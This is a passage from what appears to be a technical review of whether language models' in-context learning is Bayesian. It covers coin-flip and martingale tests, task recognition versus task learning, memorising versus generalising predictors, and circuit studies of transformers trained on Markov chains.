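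That evidence is mixed even for coin flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including actual flips in the prompt worked better, and three were enough to reduce the error significantly, though some remained after a hundred. Gupta and colleagues attribute the error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

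Their results make that hard to accept in full. A prior weak enough for three flips to shift should hardly matter after a hundred. They also fitted a discount factor γ, which multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence each time a new flip arrives. An ordinary Bayesian predictor for a fixed coin has γ = 1. The best fits ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. With a discount of γ, the evidence can never weigh more than 1/(1 − γ) flips, or about 1.4 for Gemma and 11 for Mistral. At γ = 0.31, the fitted rule eventually gives heads a chance of at least 69% after any head and at most 31% after any tail, which is close to copying the last flip.

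*BayesBench* (2026) gives models up to 100 flips, one at a time, and reports a different pattern. The models' predictions generally move in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stay too close to 50% and those of larger models often become far too confident.

### The martingale test

Comparing a model with one particular Bayesian predictor leaves open whether some other prior would fit it better. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested a property that Bayesian prediction must have whatever the prior, provided that the order of the data carries no information. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Coin flips are exchangeable, and so are draws from an urn when each ball goes back. The property is

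p(next item = z | data so far) = p(any later item = z | data so far)

In the earlier urn example, after two red balls, the chance that the third is red is 0.76. If the third is red, the chance of a red fourth ball rises to 0.79, and if it isn't, the chance falls to 0.68. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of a red fourth ball is 0.76 × 0.79 + 0.24 × 0.68, which is 0.76 again. A forecast that stays the same on average is called a martingale. Intuitively, a predictor can't learn anything about the urn by imagining further draws.

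Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of observations, let them generate more, and checked whether the average drifted. They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 more, they drifted more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the reported setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

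The failure was not entirely a surprise, because Xie and colleagues had found that reordering the same four examples could change their transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Exact Bayesian prediction was also never very plausible for a network that only approximates its training distribution. The important question is how much the violations matter.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, answer it in bits. They prove that

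average loss in one order = loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using a single order

where both losses are relative to a Bayesian predictor and the cost is never negative. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions cost 0.020 bits per flip more than the Bayesian ones, and those of the 14-billion-weight version 0.011 bits. (Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of an even guess into each prediction, which prevents infinite losses.) An excess of 0.020 bits is what a predictor would pay for giving a fair coin a 58% chance of heads. That sounds small, but after 256 flips an exact Bayesian predictor loses only about 0.003 bits per flip through not knowing the coin's bias. The model's excess is several times larger.

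Chlon and colleagues also test whether a simpler method, predicting each symbol with its observed frequency, would explain the model's predictions as well. This method gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. With four possible symbols and a single example, Qwen2.5-7B was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency-based one. After 256 examples the difference was 0.001 bits, because the two methods then make nearly the same predictions. This is good evidence that the model reserves some probability for symbols it hasn't seen. But the comparison used predictions averaged over many orders of the same examples, and an actual forecast uses only one order.

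The order effects seem to come mainly from the signals that mark each token's position in a transformer's input. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count within each example, variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21. Small transformers they trained without position signals showed no order effect. Such a network would be useless for springs, where the order of the spring's positions carries most of the information.

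Another defence is that the drift is temporary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that settling is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. Settling also gives little support to the model's first answer, because the final distribution differs from the initial one.

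None of these tests directly covers a moving mass. Positions in a spring series are not exchangeable, and the forecast should change from one moment to the next. A comparable test would fit the constant c to each of the model's continuations of many spring series and check whether c drifts, on average, from the value implied by the model's earlier predictions.

The conclusion that inference needs stored knowledge does not depend on exact Bayesian prediction, because any procedure that goes beyond the data needs some bias. Suppose a model simply copied whatever followed the last similar number. It would break Bayes' rule on most data, but it would still be biased towards repetition, and if that bias came from training, the model would be using stored knowledge. The martingale failures therefore count against the weighted-average account, including its precise description of when a prior should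 give way to evidence, but they do not show that recall and inference are alternatives.

The weaker claim, that a network's predictions depend on its weights, is close to a truism. The Bayesian version was more interesting because it implied how much the stored knowledge should matter after a given amount of data.

### Whether a Bayesian account can be wrong

A sceptic may reply that the Bayesian version is also empty, because every predictor is Bayesian under some prior. The prior gives a weight of 1 to one hypothesis, that the data follow the predictor's own probabilities. Bayes' rule can't change a weight of 1, so the posterior predictive always equals the predictor's output. This is true even of a predictor that copies the last coin flip or one that always answers "heads".

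This worry arises in practice with Gupta and colleagues' discount factor, γ. Discounting old flips is a mistake if the coin's bias is fixed, but a predictor should give recent flips more weight if the bias changes over time. Their test sequences did change, from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. A low γ can therefore be described either as faulty updating or as sensible updating under a prior in which the bias is likely to change. Because γ was fitted separately to each model, the good fit is weak evidence for either description.

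One good answer is to limit the hypotheses. If each hypothesis is that the flips are independent and the coin's bias is fixed, the order of the flips is irrelevant under every prior, so the claim that some prior fits can be tested. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that a predictor for which order never matters is Bayesian under some prior of this kind. The choice of prior also makes little difference after a moderate number of observations. When Falck and colleagues replaced a uniform prior over biases with one that strongly favours low values, the range of results they would accept as Bayesian moved by only about 0.0001. The failures they found therefore count against every reasonable prior over fixed biases, but not against priors that allow the bias to change.

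Another answer is to fix the prior before looking at the model's behaviour. Feder and Urbanke calculated their reference from the training distribution alone, so any of the predicted numbers could have turned out wrong. This is the strongest evidence for the Bayesian account, but the method requires knowing the full training distribution, which nobody does for a language model.

Aswadi and colleagues offer a way to estimate a model's prior from its own output. They had a transformer trained on simulated coin flips generate many long sequences from an empty prompt, and treated the share of ones in each sequence as a draw from its prior. Repeating this after a prompt containing flips gives draws from its posterior. For a prompt with 5 ones in 32 flips, the draws closely matched the exact posterior. One can then test whether Bayes' rule connects the two sets of draws, without fitting any parameters.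 But the method requires generated sequences to stabilise without drifting, and Falck and colleagues found that language models often fail to meet this condition.

Accurate forecasts alone would not identify the prior. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two priors over the coefficients of a linear equation. After one observation, both lead to the same average prediction, although the predicted outcomes form one cluster under the first prior and two under the second. A model's best guess for a spring's next position may likewise be compatible with several different kinds of stored physics.

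The Bayesian account can be proved wrong only once someone has specified the prior, or at least the range of hypotheses. It has passed demanding tests on small transformers with known training data. For language models, its exact form has failed on coin flips and simple numerical data, and its looser forms are still too flexible to predict much about how these models handle physics.

### What the conclusion leaves open

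Even if stored knowledge is a component of inference, the components might sit in different circuits. Feder and Urbanke write a Bayesian prediction in two parts:

prediction = F(S(data))

S summarises the data, and F turns the summary into a forecast. For the coins, S counts heads and tails. The prior appears only in F, so the same three heads and one tail give a forecast of 76% under one prior and 67% under another. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention accumulates S while feedforward blocks learn F. If language models work like this, they do have separate mechanisms for stored knowledge and evidence. It would still be a mistake to ask which one produced the forecast, because F takes the summary from S as its input, and S alone gives only a count of heads and tails, not a probability.

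The division may not always be this clean. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, study simplified transformers that estimate the coefficients of a linear equation from examples, with a fixed limit on how much information the examples can share. When the prior over the coefficients is a bell curve, a single attention layer is optimal. When the prior has a branching structure, like a family tree, several layers do better. Each layer uses what earlier layers found to choose what to extract from the examples, which narrows the search one branch at a time. In such a network, the prior affects which evidence the model collects as well as how it interprets that evidence, so the model starts using its stored knowledge before it has finished collecting evidence.

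## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

The most careful attempts to separate recall from inference in language models used text rather than motion. They distinguish two forms of in-context learning: task recognition, in which the model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows from training, and task learning, in which it works out the rule for a task not met in training from the prompt.

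### Scrambled and replaced labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by tampering with the labels on examples. They gave GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, 16 sets of texts to classify, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative. In some prompts the example labels were correct. In others they were random, so a glowing review might carry the label "negative". A random-label prompt still reveals that the task is to judge sentiment, but the pairing of texts with labels is useless. Pan and colleagues define recognition as prediction that ignores this pairing:

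p(label | text, example pairs) = p(label | text, example texts, example labels)

To test learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned them for every prompt, and removed any wording that described the task. The model had to learn from the examples which symbol matched which kind of text.

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples in the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary symbols as with correct natural labels. Pan and colleagues concluded that recognition and learning are distinct abilities. Later work seemed to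 agree: Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two compete during training, and Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) traced them to different attention heads in newer models in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

However, the arbitrary symbols tested only a small amount of learning. A model that labels reviews "0" or "1" can still rely on its stored concept of sentiment, and then it only has to learn which symbol means positive, which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may map the patterns in the prompt back to concepts from training, and write that one could consider this an advanced form of task recognition.

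### Two modes from one prior

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, showed that a single Bayesian predictor can produce both behaviours. In their model, each task is a linear function with weights w, and the training tasks fall into groups. The prior is a mixture of bell curves, one for each group, with centre w_m and probability π_m. The prediction for a new input x is

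prediction = Σ π_m · (w_m · x)

after the prompt has updated both the probabilities and the centres. Updating the probabilities favours the groups that fit the examples best. Updating the centres moves every group towards the function that the examples suggest. Lin and Lee speak of task retrieval when the changes in probability dominate, which tends to happen with few examples, and of task learning when the shifts of the centres dominate.

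The earlier predictor of g worked the same way. The odds in its table show the change in probability, and the two columns of component estimates show the shifts.

Lin and Lee also tested the idea on GPT-4. They gave it addition examples whose answers all followed an altered rule, then compared its own answers with both ordinary addition and the altered rule.

| Examples in the prompt | Answers that fit ordinary addition | Answers that fit the altered rule |
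|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

Two examples that contradicted ordinary addition made GPT-4 much more likely to add in the ordinary way. They were enough to identify the task as something like addition, but not enough to outweigh the usual rule. One would expect this from a strong prior on ordinary addition and a weaker one on its variants. The table doesn't prove that GPT-4 follows Lin and Lee's formula, since a model with two separate mechanisms could produce similar figures.

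The account also explains why extra examples sometimes reduce accuracy. GPT-3's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee suggest that a few examples can favour the wrong group before there are enough of them to correct the error. Xie and colleagues had instead attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format of the prompt. The account also implies that random labels should eventually reduce accuracy, because a model given enough of them will start to fit them. Pan and colleagues had stopped at 32 examples. When Lin and Lee used longer prompts with newer models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2, errors began to rise. The random-label test therefore isolates recognition only while the prompt is short.

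### The same rule with different priors

Lin and Lee assume a network that has learned its training distribution perfectly. But training only ever covers a finite number of tasks, and these usually come from some wider range. The memorising predictor, M, considers only the seen tasks, and the generalising predictor, G, considers the whole range:

M(next | data) = Σ p(next | w, data) p(w | data), summed over the seen tasks

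G(next | data) = ∫ p(next | w, data) p(w | data) dw, over all possible tasks

Both are the posterior predictive, and only the prior differs.

Linear regression makes the difference concrete. Each example pairs an input x with an output y = w · x plus noise of variance σ². The memorising predictor uses a weighted average of the seen weight vectors w_i:

w_M = Σ a_i w_i, with a_i proportional to exp(−Σ (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²)

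If the tasks come from a standard bell curve, the generalising predictor is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit with a slight pull towards zero:

w_G = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, and y lists the outputs.

For instance, suppose there is a single input, training covered only the slopes 1 and 2, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt comes from a new slope, 1.4, and for simplicity every example has an input of 1 and an output of exactly 1.4.

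| Examples | Memorising predictor's slope | Generalising predictor's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.38 |

After one example, the memorising predictor is right only by luck. One example is too little to distinguish the two seen slopes, and their weighted average happens to be 1.40. More examples make its estimate worse, because the slope 1 fits slightly better than the slope 2 and eventually gets all the weight. The memorising predictor is more accurate when the true slope is on its list. If the true slope were 1, its estimate would reach 1.00 after four examples, while the generalising predictor's would reach only 0.94.

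The name "memorising predictor" is a little misleading. The predictor has memorised the possible slopes, but it still needs the prompt to choose among them, and it does this by the same kind of inference as the generalising predictor. The generalising predictor also depends on a stored prior, which lets it handle a slope that training never included, but not a curve.

### The task-diversity threshold

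In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on regression problems with eight inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt, varying the number of different weight vectors in training. With up to about 64 vectors, the networks closely matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on the seen tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of vectors grew further, the networks approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did.

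There was also a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors. Below it, more training on the same tasks eventually pushed the network towards the memorising predictor. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss than the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues also tested weight vectors between pairs of those seen in training. A network trained on 32 vectors failed on these much as the memorising predictor does, while one trained on 2¹⁵ did as well as ridge regression.

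Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network simply had an imprecise memory of so many vectors. They gave the memorising predictor a blurred version of each seen vector and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. The threshold rose only roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Both results are good reasons to think the network was not just interpolating between stored answers.

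Above the threshold, the network behaves like ridge regression, which is Bayesian under the broader prior. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the memorising predictor. The puzzle is how a network acquires a broader prior than its training tasks justify.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer an answer for three kinds of problem in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In the first, each task is an urn with its own mixture of balls, and the network predicts the next ball. The memorising predictor averages over the urns seen in training, while the generalising predictor counts the balls drawn so far and adds one to each count. The second, linear regression, works as described above. In the third, classification, the prompt lists labelled items and ends with an unlabelled item that resembles one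 of them. The generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the prompt. The memorising predictor, which comes closer to plain recall here than in the other two problems, ignores the prompt's examples and compares the final item with those stored from training.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and measured their position between the two predictors:

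relative distance = ½ · [1 + (d(network, G) − d(network, M)) / d(G, M)]

Here d measures how far two sets of predictions differ. The result is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. With few tasks, networks soon came to resemble the memorising predictor, while with many they stayed near the generalising one throughout training. With intermediate numbers, such as 64 tasks in regression or 256 urns, they first approached the generalising predictor and later moved to the memorising one. The ability to handle new tasks therefore appeared during training and then faded, a pattern called transient generalisation.

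The proposed explanation treats training itself as a choice between hypotheses. A network's output is a weighted average,

prediction = p · M + (1 − p) · G

and the weight p on the memorising predictor follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training. ΔL is the difference in average loss on the training tasks, on which the memorising predictor usually does better. ΔK is the difference in complexity, and it usually favours the generalising predictor because the memorising one has to store every task. To estimate each predictor's complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data it needs and used the size of the smallest resulting file as K. They set ΔK = log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β). The constants α, β and γ account for how efficiently networks learn from data and how strongly they favour simple solutions.

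Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term catches up and the network begins to memorise. The two balance at

N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and also reduce its advantage in loss, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK and halving ΔL would delay the switch by a factor of 16. This could explain both transient generalisation and the apparent threshold, since with enough tasks the switch would come long after training had ended.

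The account fits the networks well. Wurgaft and colleagues compared it with 72 sets of 11 training runs. They fitted the three constants separately to each set, using 80% of the conditions and holding out the rest. In regression, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs on average. In classification, they agreed with the networks 92% of the time, and for the urns the rank correlation was 0.97. The predicted weight p also correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or above in all three settings, although the fit did not use that measure.

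The account does not apply to the earliest part of training. In three classification conditions, the complexity estimate was so far off that the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five. With a constant learning rate, networks also tended to level off before they fully matched the memorising predictor, which the formula does not allow.

For physics, a more important limitation is that p depends on training and not on the prompt. The predictor of g changed its odds between the textbook and open components as readings came in, but in Wurgaft and colleagues' account the memorising predictor keeps the same share of the forecast however badly it fits the prompt. On a task outside its list, that share would cause an error that more data in the prompt could not remove. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their account only to sequences from seen tasks, where this problem hardly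 arises, so it is untested in the cases that matter most for unfamiliar physics.

It is also unclear whether the threshold is real. Wurgaft and colleagues say they refute Raventós and colleagues, because their own networks kept moving towards the memorising predictor even with many tasks. But those networks were getting closer to both predictors, and were just approaching the memorising one faster. The conclusion that they would eventually move away from the generalising one is an extrapolation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a true threshold at about 7,000 tasks in a different setting, and hypothesises that networks never memorise above it. For training runs of realistic length, the two views predict much the same behaviour.

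### Generalising as unfinished memorising

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an alternative to the idea that a network contains two programs competing for control. The paper analyses regression with kernel machines, simple learners that combine fixed features and cannot develop new ones. As the amount of data grows, such a learner picks up the memorising predictor piece by piece, starting with the simplest terms. It first learns the average of the training tasks. Next it learns a term that multiplies each example's output by its input, adds up the results and applies the sum to the new input. With long prompts, this term alone is close to ridge regression. The learner picks up the terms that pull its estimate towards particular seen tasks only later.

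This is because the early terms depend only on the average and spread of the training tasks, which fully describe a bell curve. The later terms depend on finer details, such as skewness, which appear because the training set is a finite sample. On this account, a network that generalises is still partway through learning to memorise the training tasks.

If so, the number of tasks should matter less than how closely their distribution resembles a bell curve. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed features on just four tasks with three inputs, chosen to average zero and to spread equally in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorised the four after a billion training samples. They then trained transformers on 256 tasks and varied the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers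 began to memorise. Reducing the kurtosis delayed memorisation, and with zero kurtosis the transformers generalised throughout training.

The analysis covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and the transformers may well develop separate circuits. Still, a network can change from solving new tasks to reproducing old ones without having a separate mechanism for each. This undermines the common inference that such a change reveals two mechanisms.

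### Recognising an oscillator and fitting its frequency

Applied to physics, the seen tasks might be the laws in textbooks. A model that has read many textbooks plausibly has a list of laws with adjustable constants, such as constant acceleration and the harmonic oscillator (the law for a mass on an ideal spring). Its prior is then discrete at one level and continuous at another:

p(next | data) = Σ p(law | data) ∫ p(next | law, θ, data) p(θ | law, data) dθ

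The sum is over the known laws, as in the memorising predictor, and the integral is over the possible constants θ, as in the generalising predictor.

In the spring series 1.000, 0.980, 0.921, the oscillator's constant c = 2 cos(2π/T) is 1.960, where T is the period in time steps, so the period is about 31 steps. A model that selects the oscillator from its list and works out this period has recognised the law, which was in its training, and learned the period from the digits. The task is therefore already known if it means forecasting oscillators in general, but new if it means forecasting this particular one.

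Someone could accept this and still hold that recognition and learning are separate steps, with the model first choosing the law and then fitting the constant. That may happen when the prompt names the system, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiment. When only the numbers are available, Bayes' rule does not allow such a clean order, because the evidence for a law depends on its constants:

p(data | law) = ∫ p(data | law, θ) p(θ | law) dθ

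Suppose a predictor tried only an oscillator with a period of 20 steps, released from rest at 1.000. It would predict 0.951 and 0.809 next, far from the actual readings, while a constant acceleration can fit all three readings exactly. The predictor would reject the correct law because it had the wrong period. To recognise the oscillator, it has to test which periods fit, which is part of learning the period. Once the law is clear, the remaining task is mostly fitting, as in Wakayama and Suzuki's proof about mixtures of task types.

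The earlier family of second-order rules, h(t+1) = A + B · h(t) + C · h(t−1), includes every oscillator, so a predictor with a continuous prior over A, B and C could identify the oscillator law by fitting these constants, without having the law on a list. Networks can learn to make forecasts of roughly this kind. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained a transformer on systems that follow linear rules of motion, and its predictions for new systems improved as it saw more of their history. *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (2026) studies a narrower problem, in which a transformer estimates the unknown constants of a differential equation from noisy observations. In both cases, the new systems belong to a family the transformer was trained on. Transformers are less reliable outside their training families. According to Feder and Urbanke,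 Panwar and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers follow Bayesian predictions across mixtures of function families but depart from them on functions from other families.

Nobody knows how to count the physics tasks in a language model's training text, so the thresholds from regression cannot show whether such a model memorises or generalises. It may well do both, depending on the physical quantity. Textbook problems about falling objects nearly always use the same value of g, whereas problems about springs use many different stiffnesses and masses. A model trained on them could have a narrow prior for gravity and a broad one for the periods of springs. It would then fit an unfamiliar spring after a few readings, but still predict an acceleration of 9.81 m/s² for a ball thrown on an invented planet.

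## Whether the two run on separate circuits

A circuit is a set of attention heads and feedforward blocks, with the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. A language model that predicts the motion of an unfamiliar spring after a few readings, but always uses 9.81 m/s² for falling balls, might have one circuit for inference and another for recall, or a single circuit that uses a broad prior for springs and a narrow one for gravity. The model's predictions could be the same in both cases, so researchers look inside the network to try to settle the question.

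Two circuits can be separate in at least four senses. They may perform different computations, such as counting what followed each symbol in the prompt and looking up a stored table. They may have no attention heads or connections in common. One may appear much earlier in training than the other. Finally, a researcher may be able to change either one without changing the other.

The two mechanisms can be separate in some of these four senses and not others. One attention head can take part in two computations, and a network can contain two copies of the same computation in different heads. The strongest form of the dichotomy requires that only one circuit explain a given forecast, but none of the four senses implies this.

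### Double dissociation and its limits

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with the brain. If an injury impairs a patient on one task but not on another, the first task may simply be harder. If a second patient has the reverse pattern, difficulty alone can't explain both results, and many researchers conclude that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. This pair of findings is called a double dissociation. Interpretability researchers often argue in the same way, using ablations instead of injuries.

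But a system with only one mechanism can also produce a double dissociation. The earlier predictor of g is an example. Suppose it takes six readings on an invented planet where g is 9.0, and their average is 9.0. It also takes six readings on Earth, and their average happens to be 10.1, which is 0.29 too high. The only thing that varies is the prior weight on the textbook component:

| Prior weight on the textbook value | Estimate on the planet (true value 9.0) | Estimate on Earth (true value 9.81) |
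|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9.64 | 9.87 |
| 95% | 9.28 | 9.87 |
| 1% | 9.00 | 10.08 |

Raising the weight above 95% makes the estimate on the planet worse and leaves the one on Earth unchanged. Lowering it below 95% makes the estimate on Earth worse and improves the one on the planet. Both interventions change the same number in the same formula, but someone who saw only these results might conclude that the predictor has separate modules for inference and recall, and that each intervention had affected one of them.

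Dunn and Kirsner analysed this problem in 1988. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) reports their argument that the usual conclusion requires assuming that each manipulation affects only one process and that each task reflects only one process. Researchers can rarely be confident of either assumption, because these are usually the things they are trying to find out.

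Dunn and Kirsner also proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, which requires performance on the two tasks to rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. A single process cannot produce both results if performance on each task always rises, or always falls, as the process gets stronger. The predictor of g would pass this test, because more readings improve both estimates on average, while lowering the textbook weight improves one and worsens the other. Passing shows that the predictor's accuracy depends on both the prior and the amount of evidence, but not that it has two circuits.

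A reversed association also doesn't show that two processes are independent. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which performance on the first task is p₁ + p₂, where p₂ is always −p₁². As p₁ grows from zero, performance on this task rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the second task depends on p₁ alone, the two tasks first improve together and then move in opposite directions, even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

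*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically damaging the parts of a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its actual modules. Sternberg cites one study that found double dissociations in artificial networks without any modules, and another which argued that this happens only in relatively small networks. The clearest circuit studies use very small transformers, so a double dissociation in them may not be evidence of separate mechanisms.

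Sternberg prefers a different criterion, separate modifiability, under which two parts of a process are modules if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence is a pair of manipulations within a single task, each of which changes one part but not the other. Comparing whole tasks is riskier because every task involves many processes. For example, sleep loss impairs so many tasks that some researchers took it to affect all thinking. An analysis of reaction times within a task suggested instead that it slows the identification of what people see but not their choice of response. Comparing tasks could not have shown this because nearly every task involves some perception.

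Often the only available measure combines both parts, and then the test also needs a rule for how they combine. A forecast is a measure of this kind. After four readings, the textbook component of the g predictor gives

estimate = 0.86 × stored value + 0.14 × average of the readings

Raising the stored value by 1 raises the estimate by 0.86, and raising the average reading by 1 raises it by 0.14. Neither effect depends on the other quantity, so the two contributions add and pass Sternberg's test, but the estimate always uses both. If researchers could edit a language model's stored value for gravity without affecting how it uses the prompt, they would have shown separability in the fourth sense, but the model could still combine recall and inference in every forecast.

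### Four strategies for predicting a chain

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the most detailed account of separate circuits. The researchers used Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a ten-by-ten table with the probability of every next state after every current state. They drew K tables at random, kept them fixed, and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences generated from them. Each layer had one attention block and one feedforward block. They then tested the model on sequences from both the training tables and new ones.

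A network can approach this problem in four ways, depending on whether it memorises the tables and whether it looks at single states or neighbouring pairs:

| | Single states | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state as often as it has occurred so far | Count what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Memorising | Use the frequencies of states to identify the chain, then look up its table | Use the pairs to identify the chain, then look up its table |

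Gibson and colleagues calculated the predictions of an exact Bayesian predictor for each of the four strategies and compared the network's predictions with them throughout training. Every network began by predicting from the frequencies of single states. When K was small, the network then began memorising, first with single states and then gradually with pairs. When K was larger, its loss dropped abruptly as it learned to count pairs, and it could then also predict new chains. With intermediate values of K, the network also learned to count pairs but later gradually shifted to memorising, the same transient generalisation that Wurgaft and colleagues saw.

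The researchers then traced the circuit behind each strategy. They recorded the signal on every connection between blocks, replaced one connection's signal with its average, and measured how much the predictions changed. The two circuits that use pairs worked quite differently.

The generalising circuit is an induction head, which predicts the next state from the sequence without a stored table. At each position, the first attention layer copies in the previous state. The second attention layer then attends to positions whose copied state matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. Suppose the sequence so far is 3 7 1 3 7 4 3 2 3. The states that followed the earlier 3s are 7, 7 and 2, so the circuit gives 7 a probability of about two thirds and 2 about one third.

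The memorising circuit also begins by copying in the previous state. But the first feedforward block then turns each neighbouring pair into a list of numbers, λ, and the second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence without searching for matches. The second feedforward block combines the average with the current state to make the prediction:

φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence

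prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

Gibson and colleagues call this an encoder-pool-decoder circuit and call φ a task vector, an internal activation that represents the prompt's task and steers later layers. The encoding λ has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear encoding would keep only the frequencies of single states and lose the information about pairs.

To test whether the network uses φ this way, the researchers ran it on a sequence from chain A and replaced its task vector, φ, with one from a sequence from chain B. The network then predicted according to B's table, although every state in its prompt came from A. So φ causally affects the prediction, and the second feedforward block must get the table from its weights. Probes suggest that φ contains the probability of each stored chain given the sequence, rather than a summary of the pair counts. During training, the information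 in φ about the chain's identity grew towards its maximum (6 bits for 64 chains).

The two circuits are clearly separate in what they compute, because one matches earlier states and the other identifies a stored chain. Their components overlap much more. Both circuits copy the previous state in the first attention layer and rely on the first feedforward block. They also share the second attention layer, which searches in one case and averages in the other.

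More importantly for the dichotomy, the memorising circuit also needs the prompt to infer which of its stored tables applies, as the memorising predictor does.

### A race and a bottleneck

Two thresholds separate memorising from generalising in these networks, and they have different causes. Above the first, at about K = 94, networks learn to count pairs before they start to memorise. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. Suppose the network's output is a weighted average of two circuits' predictions. Training gives more weight to the circuit that currently predicts better, so the other receives weaker corrections and learns more slowly. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit ends up with most of the weight, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

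The evidence for a race is good. The researchers trained 64 networks with K = 94 that differed only in their random starting points. Some formed an induction head quickly, while others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. The researchers then slowed the development of attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs and early memorising does not, and the threshold roughly doubled. The network's architecture was unchanged, so a limit on what the network could represent cannot explain the doubling. Giving the second feedforward block the identity of the chain that produced each sequence made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. These results support separability in the third sense, at least for these two strategies.

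The second threshold, at about K = 7,000, is probably caused by limited capacity. The researchers estimated it by extrapolation rather than observing it directly. Below the threshold, the time between the start of pair counting and the later switch to memorising grew rapidly with K, and they calculated the K at which it would become infinite. Extrapolating from the share of chains that networks memorised gave a lower figure of about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the decoder reduced the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. Storing thousands of tables and retrieving the right one seems to be harder for the network than working out which chain is present.

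### A memorising circuit that generalises

Gibson and colleagues found that the memorising circuit can also generalise. They trained the simplified version, which cannot form an induction head, on increasingly many chains. With enough chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, the network predicted new chains nearly as well as exact pair counting does. A ten-by-ten table of probabilities has 100 entries, so a task vector of that size can hold a whole table estimated from the prompt. The decoder can then read the probabilities from the vector instead of retrieving them from its weights.

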